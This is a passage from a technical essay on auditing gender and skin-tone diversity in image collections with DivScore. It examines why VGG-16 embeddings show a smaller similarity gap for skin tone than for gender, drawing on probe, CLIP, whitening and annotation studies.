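A small control set adds noise because the auditor knows the group means only approximately. With 25 images per half, the average squared error of each estimated mean is up to 0.04, or 0.08 for both together. This total is about a ninth of the squared distance between the gender means but half of the squared distance between the skin-tone means. Where this noise is the main source of error, the skin-tone error is also about 4.4 times larger, but 4.4 times as many labels are enough to compensate, because the extra labels both improve the estimated means and average out more of the remaining noise.

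These ratios assume that portraits vary equally along the gender line and the skin-tone line, which nobody appears to have measured for these embeddings. They also account only for ordinary sampling noise, not the occasional near-zero denominator, so the skin-tone errors with only 50 controls could be more than 4.4 times as large. Keswani and Celis reserved only 200 portraits for building control sets, so they could not have checked either estimate of the number of labels needed.

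## Does the network encode skin tone more weakly than gender?

The simplest explanation for the two gaps is that VGG-16's embeddings contain less information about skin tone than about gender. The network learned to recognise objects, and signs of gender may help with that more than skin tone does.

Similarity gaps of 0.35 and 0.08 fit this explanation but don't establish it, because how well a classifier can predict an attribute also depends on the spread within each group. The skin-tone means are 0.40 apart. The groups would hardly overlap if the spread along the line between the means were 0.1, but they would overlap a lot if it were 0.4.

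### What object recognition rewards

VGG-16 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, without labels for gender or skin tone. Each training step adjusted the network to make fewer sorting mistakes, so a visual feature tends to remain in the last layers if it helps with the sorting or usually appears with something that does.

Many signs of gender presentation meet that condition. The 1,000 categories include suits, Windsor ties, gowns, lipstick and wigs, but no skin tones. The larger ImageNet taxonomy also has labels for "makeup" and "beard", which *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) classes as attributes of people. A network that has learned to detect ties and hair accessories will tend to give women's and men's official portraits different embeddings.

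The effects of separate cues also add up. If each cue shifts the embedding at right angles to the others, the squared distances sum. The squared distance between group means is 0.70 for gender and 0.16 for skin tone, so four or five cues, each as strong as the whole skin-tone difference, would produce the distance for gender. Hair, make-up, clothing, facial hair and face shape could plausibly be enough. Skin tone also has visible correlates, such as hair texture, but probably fewer that help to classify objects.

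There is some direct evidence that networks encode gender together with other cues. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and found a unit that responded to women in celebrity photographs but also to a hairstyle.

Colour is a less dependable guide to what an object is. A car can be red or blue, and a dog looks darker in the shade. People who train image networks therefore often change the colours of the training images at random, so that the network learns to give the same answer regardless of colour. VGG-16 was trained with random shifts to the red, green and blue levels of each image. Many self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, go further. They make two altered copies of each image, often with different colours, and train the network to treat the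 copies alike. An embedding that preserved the exact colours would do worse at this task.

This could make an encoder less sensitive to skin tone, especially since skin covers only part of a portrait. But it needn't remove the signal, because shifting the colour of a whole image changes the face, the shirt and the wall behind them together. A network can therefore learn to ignore the overall tint and still respond to how dark the face is compared with the shirt.

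The network could also lose information about skin tone and gender at different stages. Keswani and Celis took their embeddings from the last fully connected layer, while earlier layers are closer to the pixels and may keep more colour. If the skin-tone gap were closer in size to the gender gap in the early layers, that would suggest the network discards colour as it processes the image.

Information about skin tone could also be lost when the embeddings are compressed to 300 numbers. If VGG-16 encodes a skin-tone difference along a direction in which the embeddings vary little, the compression would discard it. The gap of 0.08 therefore reflects the combined effect of the network and the compression.

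### A face-recognition network that separates race better than gender

If training determines what an encoder keeps, training it on a different task should change what it keeps. Face recognition is a good comparison because it depends on features that stay the same across photographs of a person. Skin tone is fairly stable apart from changes in lighting, while clothes and make-up can change daily.

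Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Face Verification*, trained a network to tell people apart, using about 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities. The photographs were roughly balanced by skin tone. They then calculated average cosine similarities within and between groups on a separate set of faces. Their network is now dated, but it shows that the gap between within-group and between-group similarity isn't always larger for gender than for skin tone.

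| Group | Similarity within group (thousandths) | Similarity to other groups (thousandths) | Difference (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Asian | 8.81 | 3.00 | 5.81 |
| Indian | 31.62 | 3.04 | 28.58 |
| African | 19.98 | −0.15 | 20.13 |
| Female | 7.27 | 3.92 | 3.35 |
| Male | 5.92 | 3.92 | 2.00 |

The gender gap γ is the average of the last two differences, about 0.0027. Sarridis and colleagues don't report the similarity between African and Caucasian faces, so we have to estimate the gap for that pair. If the similarity lies between the two groups' average similarities to everyone else, the gap is 0.010 to 0.011, about four times the gender gap. In VGG-16, by contrast, the gender gap was about four times the skin-tone gap.

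All these values are tiny compared with VGG-16's because the training pushes photographs of different people apart, which leaves their average similarity close to zero whether or not the people belong to the same group. The order of the gaps is therefore more informative than their size.

The racial groups also differ in face shape, not only in skin tone. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that skin tone may explain why African and Caucasian faces are well separated, but they didn't test this. They also cropped the images to the face, which removes much of the hair and clothing that can indicate gender. The comparison with VGG-16 therefore varies both the photographs and the training task.

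Switching to this network wouldn't be enough to make DivScore work. Under the same assumption about African and Caucasian pairs, the denominator would be about 0.020 for the African half of the control set and between 0.001 and 0.002 for the Caucasian half. The smaller denominator could easily fall to zero by chance. With 25 control images per half, the squared sampling error in the two group means totals about 0.08, while the squared distance between the true means is about 0.02.

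### What the same-gender retrieval tests measure

Two 2022 studies from Meta reported results by skin tone, but they tested whether similar faces matched in gender, so they do not directly show how strongly a network encodes skin tone. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues designed the test, and Goyal, Duval and colleagues applied it to larger networks in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They took 2,982 pictures of people who had stated their own gender and whose skin type annotators had rated on the Fitzpatrick scale. For each picture, they used cosine similarity to find the closest match among 24,108 other faces, then checked whether the two people had the same gender.

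The next table shows how often they did, by the gender and skin tone of the person in the original picture. The first three networks have the same design.

| Training images | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 58.2% | 75.1% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet, without labels | 50.3% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
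| 1 billion from Instagram, without labels | 78.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| The same number from Instagram, larger network | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% |

These numbers measure how well the networks match gender for people of different skin tones. They don't measure whether the closest face had a similar skin tone, which the researchers couldn't check because the 24,108 faces had no Fitzpatrick labels.

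The low scores for darker-skinned women are consistent with either strong or weak encoding of skin tone. The network might match a darker-skinned woman with a man because their shared dark skin outweighs the signs of gender. Or it might pick up the signs of gender in her picture poorly and match her with a man of any skin tone.

The tests are more informative about gender. Women made up 48% of the faces searched, so a random choice would have picked a woman 48% of the time. The ImageNet network trained without labels did barely better than that for darker-skinned women. This result gives little support to the idea that object recognition always produces a strong gender signal, and it agrees with the earlier finding that not all ImageNet networks encode gender.

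Goyal and colleagues found that a network trained on 1 million Instagram images matched gender about as well as one trained on ImageNet, and that one trained on 32 million did much better. They had enlarged the face crops to include more hair and clothing, so a high score doesn't mean that the network recognised gender from the face alone.

### Where CLIP holds demographic information

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP's 384 *attention heads* to find which ones carry demographic information. Attention heads combine information from different parts of an image, and each adds its own contribution to the final embedding. Earlier researchers had found heads that carry colour information, so late layers don't necessarily discard that information.

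Yasser and colleagues had CLIP assign 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. They then looked for attention heads whose output resembled CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "female person". They replaced the output of each of these heads with its average over all images, which removes whatever the head contributes about a particular image.

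Removing four heads in this way reduced the overall association between gender and the predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing four random heads from the same layers left the association at 0.381. One head in the final layer produced most of the effect among doctors. Removing only that head raised the share of female doctors labelled correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%.

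The same procedure hardly worked for age. Removing three suspect heads reduced the association only from 0.224 to 0.222, and bias slightly increased for security guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP spreads age information more widely, although they note that their method may be worse at finding it. There was also less age bias to remove. It was statistically significant in only 7 of the 42 occupations, compared with 19 for gender.

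The most important gender head was also one of the three age heads, and removing all three reduced gender bias by 0.015, almost as much as removing the four gender heads. So the study shows that CLIP encodes demographic information unevenly, but not that it encodes gender and age in entirely separate heads.

An and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or unit, is meant to represent one recognisable feature. They looked for units that were active for nearly all images of one group but not for the other groups of the same attribute. For age they report 25 such units, 10 of which were also associated with one gender.

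Such counts are weak evidence of how strongly CLIP encodes an attribute, because they depend on the size of the autoencoder and on how often a unit must be active to be counted. The number of groups in each attribute may also affect them, since the dataset has two genders, seven races and nine age bands.

Switching units off gives a better idea of their importance. An and colleagues replaced the original embedding with the autoencoder's output and measured how unevenly image searches returned people of different groups.

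| Type of bias | Random units off | Matching units off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race | 57.6 | 43.5 |

In this test, the race units mattered much more for racial bias than the gender units did for gender bias. This may be partly because the autoencoder had already reduced the gender bias from about 19 to 11, which left less for the gender units to affect.

A classifier trained on CLIP's original embeddings identified gender correctly 95.9% of the time, race 71.0% and age 55.6%. These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because always guessing the largest group would be right about half the time for gender but only about 19% of the time for race. CLIP clearly encodes a lot about race, but none of these results measures skin tone separately.

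DivScore doesn't depend on how concentrated the information is. The similarity gap would be the same whether one attention head produced the whole distance between the group means or a hundred each contributed a little.

### What a probe for skin tone would have to show

This explanation should be tested more directly with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on embeddings that can show whether an attribute is readable from them. The test would train one probe for gender and another for skin tone on the same VGG-16 embeddings of the same parliamentarians, with equal numbers of labels. If the skin-tone probe did much worse and improved little with more labels, that would be strong evidence that the network encodes skin tone weakly.

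The skin-tone probe would probably do better than chance. A gap of 0.08 across more than 1,000 portraits is too large to be sampling noise, so the embeddings contain something that differs between the groups. If the probe did nearly as well as the gender probe, a lack of information in the embeddings could not explain the large errors, and the comparison method would be the most likely cause.

A poor result could have causes other than the network, so it would need some checks. Running the probe on both the original 4,096 numbers and the compressed 300 would show whether the compression removed the information. A nonlinear classifier could detect groups that no single straight boundary separates. Measuring skin colour directly in the photographs would also help. If that measurement couldn't recover the labels either, the problem might be the labels or the lighting.

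A good result could also be misleading, because a probe could get the right answer by recognising the parliament. Portraits from one parliament may share a backdrop or lighting style, and the parliaments differ in their mix of skin tones. Training the probe on some countries and testing it on others would reduce this problem, provided both sets contained people from both skin-tone groups.

High accuracy on generated faces doesn't show that an encoder can detect skin tone in ordinary portraits. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used image generators to make faces look Hispanic or White, and classifiers distinguished the two sets with 99.8% accuracy. But the generators were prompted to make the difference visible and may have exaggerated it. They could also change hair and facial features along with skin colour.

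## Does cosine similarity miss information that the network holds?

A linear probe might predict skin tone accurately from the same embeddings for which the gap in cosine similarity is only 0.08. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every direction, including the many unrelated to skin tone, while a probe can use mainly the few that help.

### A small gap with almost perfect separation

Suppose one axis of a 300-dimensional embedding encodes an attribute. Group 0 averages 0.1 on that axis, group 1 averages −0.1, and the groups have equal averages on every other axis. Because γ is half the squared distance between the group means, it equals ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, a quarter of the reported skin-tone gap.

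Suppose also that positions on the axis follow a bell curve within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A classifier that puts images above 0 in group 0 and the rest in group 1 misclassifies an image only if it lies more than 3.3 standard deviations from its group's average, toward the other group, so it gets 99.96% of images right.

The cosine of a single pair hardly reflects the attribute. This axis adds about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the cosine of two images from the same group, and about −0.01 if they are from different groups. If the other 299 axes all vary equally, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A same-group pair then has a higher cosine than a different-group pair only about 60% of the time.

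Let dᵢ be the distance between the group means along direction i, and sᵢ the spread within a group. If the directions vary independently,

γ = ½ Σ dᵢ²

(standardised separation for the best linear probe)² = Σ (dᵢ / sᵢ)²

The gap γ doesn't account for spread, so a difference of 0.2 counts the same whether images vary by 0.03 or by 0.5 along that direction. A probe takes spread into account, so a small difference along a direction where images vary little can be more useful for classification than a large difference along one where they vary a lot.

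DivScore loses less information than a single comparison does. If the group means are accurate, its score depends only on position along the line between them, which is the useful axis in this example. DivScore would therefore work very well with an unlimited control set, despite the tiny gap. But each half of the control set has only 25 images, so the halves also differ by chance along the other 299 directions, which adds noise to the score.

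How much the irrelevant directions matter depends on how evenly the variance is distributed. Let k be the effective number of directions, which is 300 if all directions vary equally and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With 25 control images per half and group means near zero, the irrelevant directions add a chance error of about 0.07/√k to each of DivScore's denominators. Each denominator in the example should be 0.02. The chance error is a tolerable 0.004 if k is 300, but if k is 20 it is 0.016 and about one denominator in ten would be negative.

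### The gap as a share of variance

The gap is easier to interpret as a share of the total variance, the average squared distance of the embeddings from their overall average. For embeddings of length 1 this total is 1 − c, where c is the average cosine of two random images. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their means contributes ¼‖m₀ − m₁‖², or γ/2. So

share of variance = γ / (2(1 − c))

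Keswani and Celis used principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average embedding, and this brings c close to 0. Gender would then account for about 17.5% of the variance and skin tone for about 4%. These figures assume that they computed γ from the similarity they used, 1 plus the cosine. Their formal definition requires scores between 0 and 1. If they halved the scores to fit that range, both shares would double.

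If all 300 directions had equal shares, each would have 0.33%, so 4% is not small for one direction. The next table shows how often the best threshold on the line between the group means would assign an image to the correct group, for different amounts of spread within the groups. It assumes that the groups are the same size and that each follows a bell curve along that line.

| Share of within-group variance along the line | Gender | Skin tone |
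|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (an even share) | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 1% | over 99.99% | 98% |
| 5% | 98% | 82% |
| 20% | 85% | 68% |

The published gaps could therefore come from an embedding in which a simple rule could predict both gender and skin tone almost perfectly, or from one in which skin tone is hard to predict. A probe might also exceed the lower accuracies in the table, because it could tilt its boundary to cancel out irrelevant variation.

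If the gender direction alone holds at least 17.5% of the variance, k cannot exceed about 30, however evenly the rest is spread. In a skin-tone audit, gender is one of the irrelevant directions. A random control set may have more women in its dark-skinned half than in its light-skinned half, and this gender difference then looks like a difference in skin tone.

In the formula, the gap also depends on the average cosine between random pairs, so raw gaps from different encoders shouldn't be compared. If that average is 0.8, an attribute that accounts for 17.5% of the variance has a gap of only 2 × 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.07. This is smaller than the skin-tone gap in VGG-16, even though the attribute accounts for as much of the variance as gender did there.

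Encoders do differ this much. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the average cosine similarity between random ImageNet photographs at each layer of several networks. Some vision transformers had clearly positive averages in at least some layers, while most convolutional networks stayed near zero. They did not test VGG-16, and portraits resemble one another more than random ImageNet photographs do, so an auditor would have to measure c on the portraits.

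A small gap in cosine similarity can still mean that an attribute accounts for little of the variance in the embeddings. In the face-recognition network of Sarridis and colleagues, the gender gap was about 0.0027 and the average cosine between random pairs was about 0.005, so gender accounted for only about 0.13% of the variance.

### Centring and whitening

*Centring* means subtracting the average embedding from every embedding. This removes what all the images have in common, such as being portraits, so the cosine depends more on how they differ. In the case where random pairs have an average cosine of 0.8, centring would raise the gap from 0.07 to about 0.35 without adding any information.

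Centring also changes DivScore's denominators. If the auditor subtracts the midpoint of the two group means, both denominators equal γ, which is 0.08 for skin tone. This avoids unequal denominators like the 0.13 and 0.03 in the earlier invented example. But subtracting the average of a lopsided collection makes them unequal again. If 10% of the people are dark-skinned, that average lies close to the light-skinned mean, and the denominators become about 0.144 and 0.016. An auditor should therefore centre on a balanced control set, not on the collection under audit.

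Centring cannot even out the variance across directions. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with clouds of points centred on zero. The average cosine between random points is near zero in every cloud, even though in one of them the variance along one axis is 75 times the variance along the other. Keswani and Celis's features were probably already centred, so a shared direction is unlikely to explain their small skin-tone gap, but uneven variance could.

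*Whitening* deals with the unevenness. It centres the embeddings and then divides each principal direction by its standard deviation, so that all directions vary equally. In matrix form, with μ the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix,

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) applied this correction to a test of bias in text models. The test uses cosines to check, for example, whether European-American names are closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. Across seven models, whitening cut the average cosine of random pairs to 0.04 or less. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, it fell from 0.997 to 0.001.

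Of 70 test results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. One test in GPT-2 measured whether musical instruments were more strongly associated with pleasant words than weapons were. Its effect size went from −0.87 with the original cosines, which implied that weapons were more pleasant, to 1.05.

These results support the worry that cosines can mislead, but they are not evidence that cosines usually hide racial differences. Eight of the twelve associations that lost significance came from the tests of race, and in those eight cases the uncorrected cosines had probably overstated the association. The tests also measure how names relate to other words, not how far apart two groups of images lie.

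Whitening raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620. But for BERT, another text model, it lowered the correlation with ratings of sentence similarity from 0.633 to 0.578.

Whitening can magnify noise, because it gives every direction the same weight, including directions with almost no variance that may contain nothing useful. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to each variance before dividing, which limits the effect, but they did not test how much their results depend on that number.

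This objection is serious for DivScore. After whitening, each of 300 directions holds 1/300 of the variance. A two-group attribute can then account for at most 1/300 of the variance, and its gap can be at most 2/300, or about 0.0067, so whitening would shrink both published gaps. With 50 control images, the chance error in each denominator would be about 0.004, so the estimate would often be unstable even for an attribute that can be read perfectly from the embeddings.

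Whitening could still be used to test for missed information, because the gap after whitening depends on an attribute's standardised separation and not on its share of the original variance. Someone with the labels for all 1,270 portraits could whiten the embeddings and recompute both gaps. If the skin-tone gap rose from less than a quarter of the gender gap to nearly the same size, that would be good evidence that cosine similarity had missed skin-tone information that can be read from the embeddings.

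A milder correction is to delete the few directions along which the embeddings vary most. Parupudi (2026) tested 19 text encoders in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* and found that this largely restored cosine similarity's performance where a few directions had dominated. But it also deletes any information in those directions. At least one dominant direction in the portrait embeddings probably reflects gender, so deleting it might help a skin-tone audit but damage a gender audit.

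Parupudi also left the embeddings unchanged and replaced cosine with other measures. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, comparing the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings gave a rank correlation with the human labels 0.053 higher than cosine did. On the ten others, the best alternative gained only 0.001. Nobody appears to have tried other measures for skin tone.

### Race and sex in chest X-rays

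The clearest example of readable information that similarity misses comes from medicine. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each patient's sex, race and age group from the embeddings of six CLIP-style image encoders trained on X-rays and radiology reports. They used a linear probe, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image from the most similar labelled images. They kept all of a patient's images in the same part of the data so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the patient.

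The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect.

| | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP, sex | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| CXR-CLIP, race | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| CXR-CLIP, age | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| All six models, sex | 0.59–0.98 | 0.56–0.89 | 0.86–0.97 |
| All six models, race | 0.45–0.82 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.67–0.80 |
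| All six models, age | 0.65–0.87 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.77–0.84 |

In CXR-CLIP, one of the six encoders, a linear probe could detect race fairly well, but patients of the same race were barely more likely to be neighbours than by chance. Sex was easy to detect with either method. We would expect the same pattern for skin tone and gender if cosine similarity were the problem.

Results from the other encoders show that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. For race, the linear probe scored only 0.45 on BioViL and 0.54 on BioViL-T, so no single straight boundary worked there, but the small neural network still reached 0.70 and 0.67. Similarity isn't always the weaker method either. On MedCLIP, nearest neighbours scored 0.71 for sex, while the linear probe scored 0.59.

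Sourget and colleagues also plotted the embeddings along their two most variable directions. The plots for MedImageInsight, another of the six, showed no clear pattern by sex, race or age, even though a linear probe predicted sex from the same embeddings with an AUC of 0.98. The differences between group averages were small and spread over many of the embedding's numbers. A single direction could still be useful for telling groups apart, because it can combine many numbers.

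Nearest neighbours are an imperfect stand-in for DivScore, which averages over all the control images instead of picking the closest. Race in an X-ray is also only an analogy for skin tone in a photograph, because an X-ray doesn't show skin colour and a classifier must be using other features associated with the recorded race.

### Evidence from photographs

Photographs of faces give a different result. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on embeddings from unmodified general-purpose encoders. With a version of CLIP, nearest neighbours identified the ethnicity of celebrities correctly 90.6% of the time, and linear classifiers did so about 94 to 95% of the time. For gender, the figures were 99.4% and 99.7%.

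In these embeddings, people of the same ethnicity were usually neighbours, and a probe was only a few percentage points more accurate than nearest neighbours. Both accuracies are less impressive than they look, because 76% of the people in the full ethnicity dataset belong to a single one of its four categories. Ethnicity also involves more than skin tone. But if CLIP typically represented race as it does in chest X-rays, nearest neighbours should have done much worse on faces.

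*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared four encoders on photographs of skin conditions. For each encoder, it measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity had the same type of condition, and how accurately linear probes predicted that type. Encoders with more matching neighbours generally also had more accurate probes, with a correlation of 0.90. However, four encoders are too few to establish a rule, and the study tested for disease, not skin tone.

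*Skin Tone in the Wild* is the closest to a direct test of skin tone. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) labelled 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. One of the networks they tested was DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder trained without labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the ten tones, was 37%, compared with 10% for guessing. It came within one step of the label 82% of the time.

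DINOv2's accuracy of 37% is almost as high as the labels allow, because Matias and colleagues' human annotators gave exactly the same label only 38.8% of the time, though they came within one step of each other 88% of the time. The researchers tried both probes on fixed embeddings and *fine-tuning*, which changes the encoder itself, but they don't say which produced the DINOv2 result. If they fine-tuned it, the encoder may have learned about skin tone from their labels.

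Their study also shows how a skin-tone probe can give misleading results. Their own model's balanced accuracy was 0.905 when photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and test data, but fell to 0.356 on people who were not in the training data. The model had largely learned to recognise individuals and repeat the skin-tone labels they had in training.

*Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) reports 95.87% accuracy in classifying gender from smartphone photographs of faces, and linear classifiers that used only the image embeddings were competitive. This figure can't be compared with the DINOv2 result because the study used a different encoder, different photographs and two labels instead of ten. No published study appears to have probed one photographic encoder for both gender and skin tone and also measured the similarity gap for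 each.

To show that DivScore wastes information, a probe would also have to work with few labels. With 50 labelled images and 300 numbers per image, many linear rules can separate the labelled groups perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new images. A few labels may still be enough. In the skin-disease study, probes trained on ten images for each of seven types of condition did about as well as probes trained on the full training set for three of the four encoders, and better for two of those three. The fourth encoder, which its developers had specialised in skin cancer, did poorly with either training set.

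## Do the skin-tone labels and photographs shrink the gap?

The encoder may lose skin tone, or the similarity measure may miss it, but the problem could also lie in the skin-tone groups. Skin tone is continuous, raters judge it by eye on a coarse scale, and its appearance changes with the lighting. Keswani and Celis then split that scale into two groups. A person just on the dark side of the split is closer in skin tone to someone just on the light side than to the darkest-skinned person in the dataset. Even a perfect encoder would therefore give similar embeddings to many pairs of people from different groups.

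### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. According to Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, it began with four types, which predicted how easily a patient would burn during light treatment. The assessment covered hair, eyes and past sunburn as well as skin. Types 5 and 6 were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. The scale is still skewed toward lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White.

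Ellis Monk, who studies social perception and inequality and co-wrote the Schumann paper, designed the newer Monk scale for perceived skin colour. Raters match a person to one of ten swatches. The ten tones capture more variation than the six types, but neither scale has a natural boundary between "light" and "dark".

### Cutting a continuum in half

Suppose embeddings shift steadily in one direction as skin gets darker, and a collection's skin tones are spread evenly from lightest to darkest. The mean of the light half is then a quarter of the way from the lightest extreme to the darkest, and the mean of the dark half is three quarters of the way. The two means are half as far apart as the extremes. Because γ is half the squared distance between means, γ between the halves is only a quarter of γ between the extremes. A γ of 0.08 between the halves would imply 0.32 between the extremes, almost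 as large as the 0.35 for gender.

This is the best argument for attributing the gap to the groups, but it fits PPB poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries whose majorities lie at opposite ends of the scale to make the split more distinct. If the light group averaged type 2 and the dark group type 5.5, for example, the means would be 3.5 steps apart out of 5. The halves would then keep 49% of the γ between the extremes, or about 0.16, which is less than half the gender gap. Comparing extremes also favours skin tone, because the gender figure includes everyone, not just the most masculine-looking men and most feminine-looking women.

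Because skin tone is a continuum, an audit can give the wrong proportion even when γ is large. Suppose the tones in the control set are evenly spread, but everyone in the collection is only just dark enough for the dark group, 55% of the way from lightest to darkest. Their average embedding lies 60% of the way from the light mean to the dark mean, so the DivScore estimate would be 60% dark-skinned, when the correct figure is 100%. With only two labels, this mismatch between the control set and the collection can go unnoticed. The random split prevented it on PPB, but it could easily occur if PPB portraits were the control set for web images with more people in the middle of the scale.

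### How many labels would have to be wrong

Labelling errors also bring the group means closer together. Suppose a fraction e of the labels is wrong in each of two equally large groups, and that the errors are random. The average embedding of the people labelled group 0 is then (1 − e)m₀ + e·m₁, and for those labelled group 1 it is e·m₀ + (1 − e)m₁. The difference is (1 − 2e)(m₀ − m₁), so

measured γ = (1 − 2e)² × true γ

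If the true skin-tone gap were 0.35, 26% of the labels would have to be wrong to shrink it to 0.08, compared with the 50% that would be wrong if every label were assigned by coin toss.

Real labeling errors are probably less damaging than random ones, because raters mostly mislabel people near the cut, whose embeddings are close to the other group's. If tones are evenly spread, and raters guess at random within a band around the cut but label everyone else correctly, the measured γ is (1 − 4e²)² times the true one, where e is the share of all people mislabeled.

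| Wrong labels | γ that remains, random errors | γ that remains, errors near the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 64% | 92% |
| 26% | 23% | 53% |

The error rate near the cut would have to reach 36% to produce the drop from 0.35 to 0.08, which is the rate that would result from guessing for 72% of the people.

Wrong labels in the control set also bias DivScore. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random and the averages are accurate, DivScore equals the true disparity divided by (1 − 2e), so a 10% error rate would turn −0.60 into −0.75. The PPB experiment could not have revealed this bias, because its "true" disparities were calculated from the same labels as the control sets.

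### How well raters agree

The three online workers who labelled each of Celis and Keswani's occupation images also rated skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. Most of the workers agreed on the exact type for about 40% of the images, and on the light or dark half of the scale for 62%. For example, an image rated 2, 3 and 4 has no majority type but counts as light.

The higher figure is weak evidence that people agree on the halves, because three raters choosing between two options always produce a majority, even if they are all guessing. The other 38% include images that the workers couldn't label at all. Celis and Keswani also report an average kappa of 0.58, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They call this moderate but don't give separate values for gender and skin tone.

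Better photographs don't remove the disagreement. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021), three people rated two sets of nearly 1,000 mugshots of African-American men. All three chose the same Fitzpatrick type for 36% of the images in one set and 31% in the other. Showing the raters example faces didn't make them more consistent, and correcting the colours helped only slightly. But with both aids, every pair of raters was within one type of each other on at least 89% of the images.

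Keswani and Celis divide PPB between skin types 3 and 4, so mislabeling a person by one type changes their group only if they are type 3 or 4. Those two types are hard to tell apart. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three non-experts label faces and found that they rarely all agreed on types 3 and 4, so the researchers merged the two.

Researchers disagree about how much lighting can change the way skin tone looks in a photograph. Matias and colleagues warn that strong light can make someone with tone 10 on the Monk scale look like tone 3. But Krishnapriya and colleagues quote a dermatology review according to which lighting alone is unlikely to make Fitzpatrick types 5 or 6 look like types 1 to 3. The review covered published clinical images, while Matias and colleagues worked with photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, so both claims could be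 right.

Trained raters seem to cope with lighting fairly well. Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people in good and poor light and collected 25 ratings per image from five countries. The median rating averaged 0.78 steps from the one Monk had approved, whatever the lighting. The raters' location mattered, however. On a few portraits, professional photographers in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to choose 5 to 7. Dividing the scale in the middle could therefore put the same person in different groups depending on who rated them. *Skin Deep* (2023) adds that the order of the tones on a scale can affect how uncertain annotators feel.

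Random variation in lighting also has little effect on γ. It makes individual portraits harder to assign to a group, but γ depends only on the group averages, where the variation roughly cancels out. Lighting would shrink the gap only if it differed systematically between the groups, for example if photographers used a brighter exposure for darker faces.

### Could a quarter of PPB's labels be wrong?

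For PPB, three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, assigned gender and Fitzpatrick labels. A board-certified surgical dermatologist then provided the definitive skin types. The gender labels probably have fewer errors, because the annotators could use names and titles as well as the photograph, while skin type had to be judged from the photograph alone. Buolamwini and Gebru don't say how often the annotators agreed with the dermatologist. They expected some skin-type labels to be off by one type, which is partly why they merged the six types into two groups.

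The country figures give a rough check on the labels.

| Parliament | Portraits | Darker | Lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Senegal | 149 | 100% | 0% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 100% | 0% |
| Sweden | 349 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Finland | 197 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 0% | 100% |

An error rate of 26% would mean about 330 wrong labels. Outside South Africa, nearly everyone's label matches the skin tone of most people in their country. Nationality doesn't determine skin tone, but this pattern would be unlikely with hundreds of errors. If the labels from the other five parliaments are right, all the errors would be among the South African labels, and three quarters of those would be wrong. It isn't credible that a dermatologist looking at official portraits would make that many mistakes. An overall error rate of 5% is more plausible, and it would lower the gap by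 at most about a fifth.

### Skin tone and country

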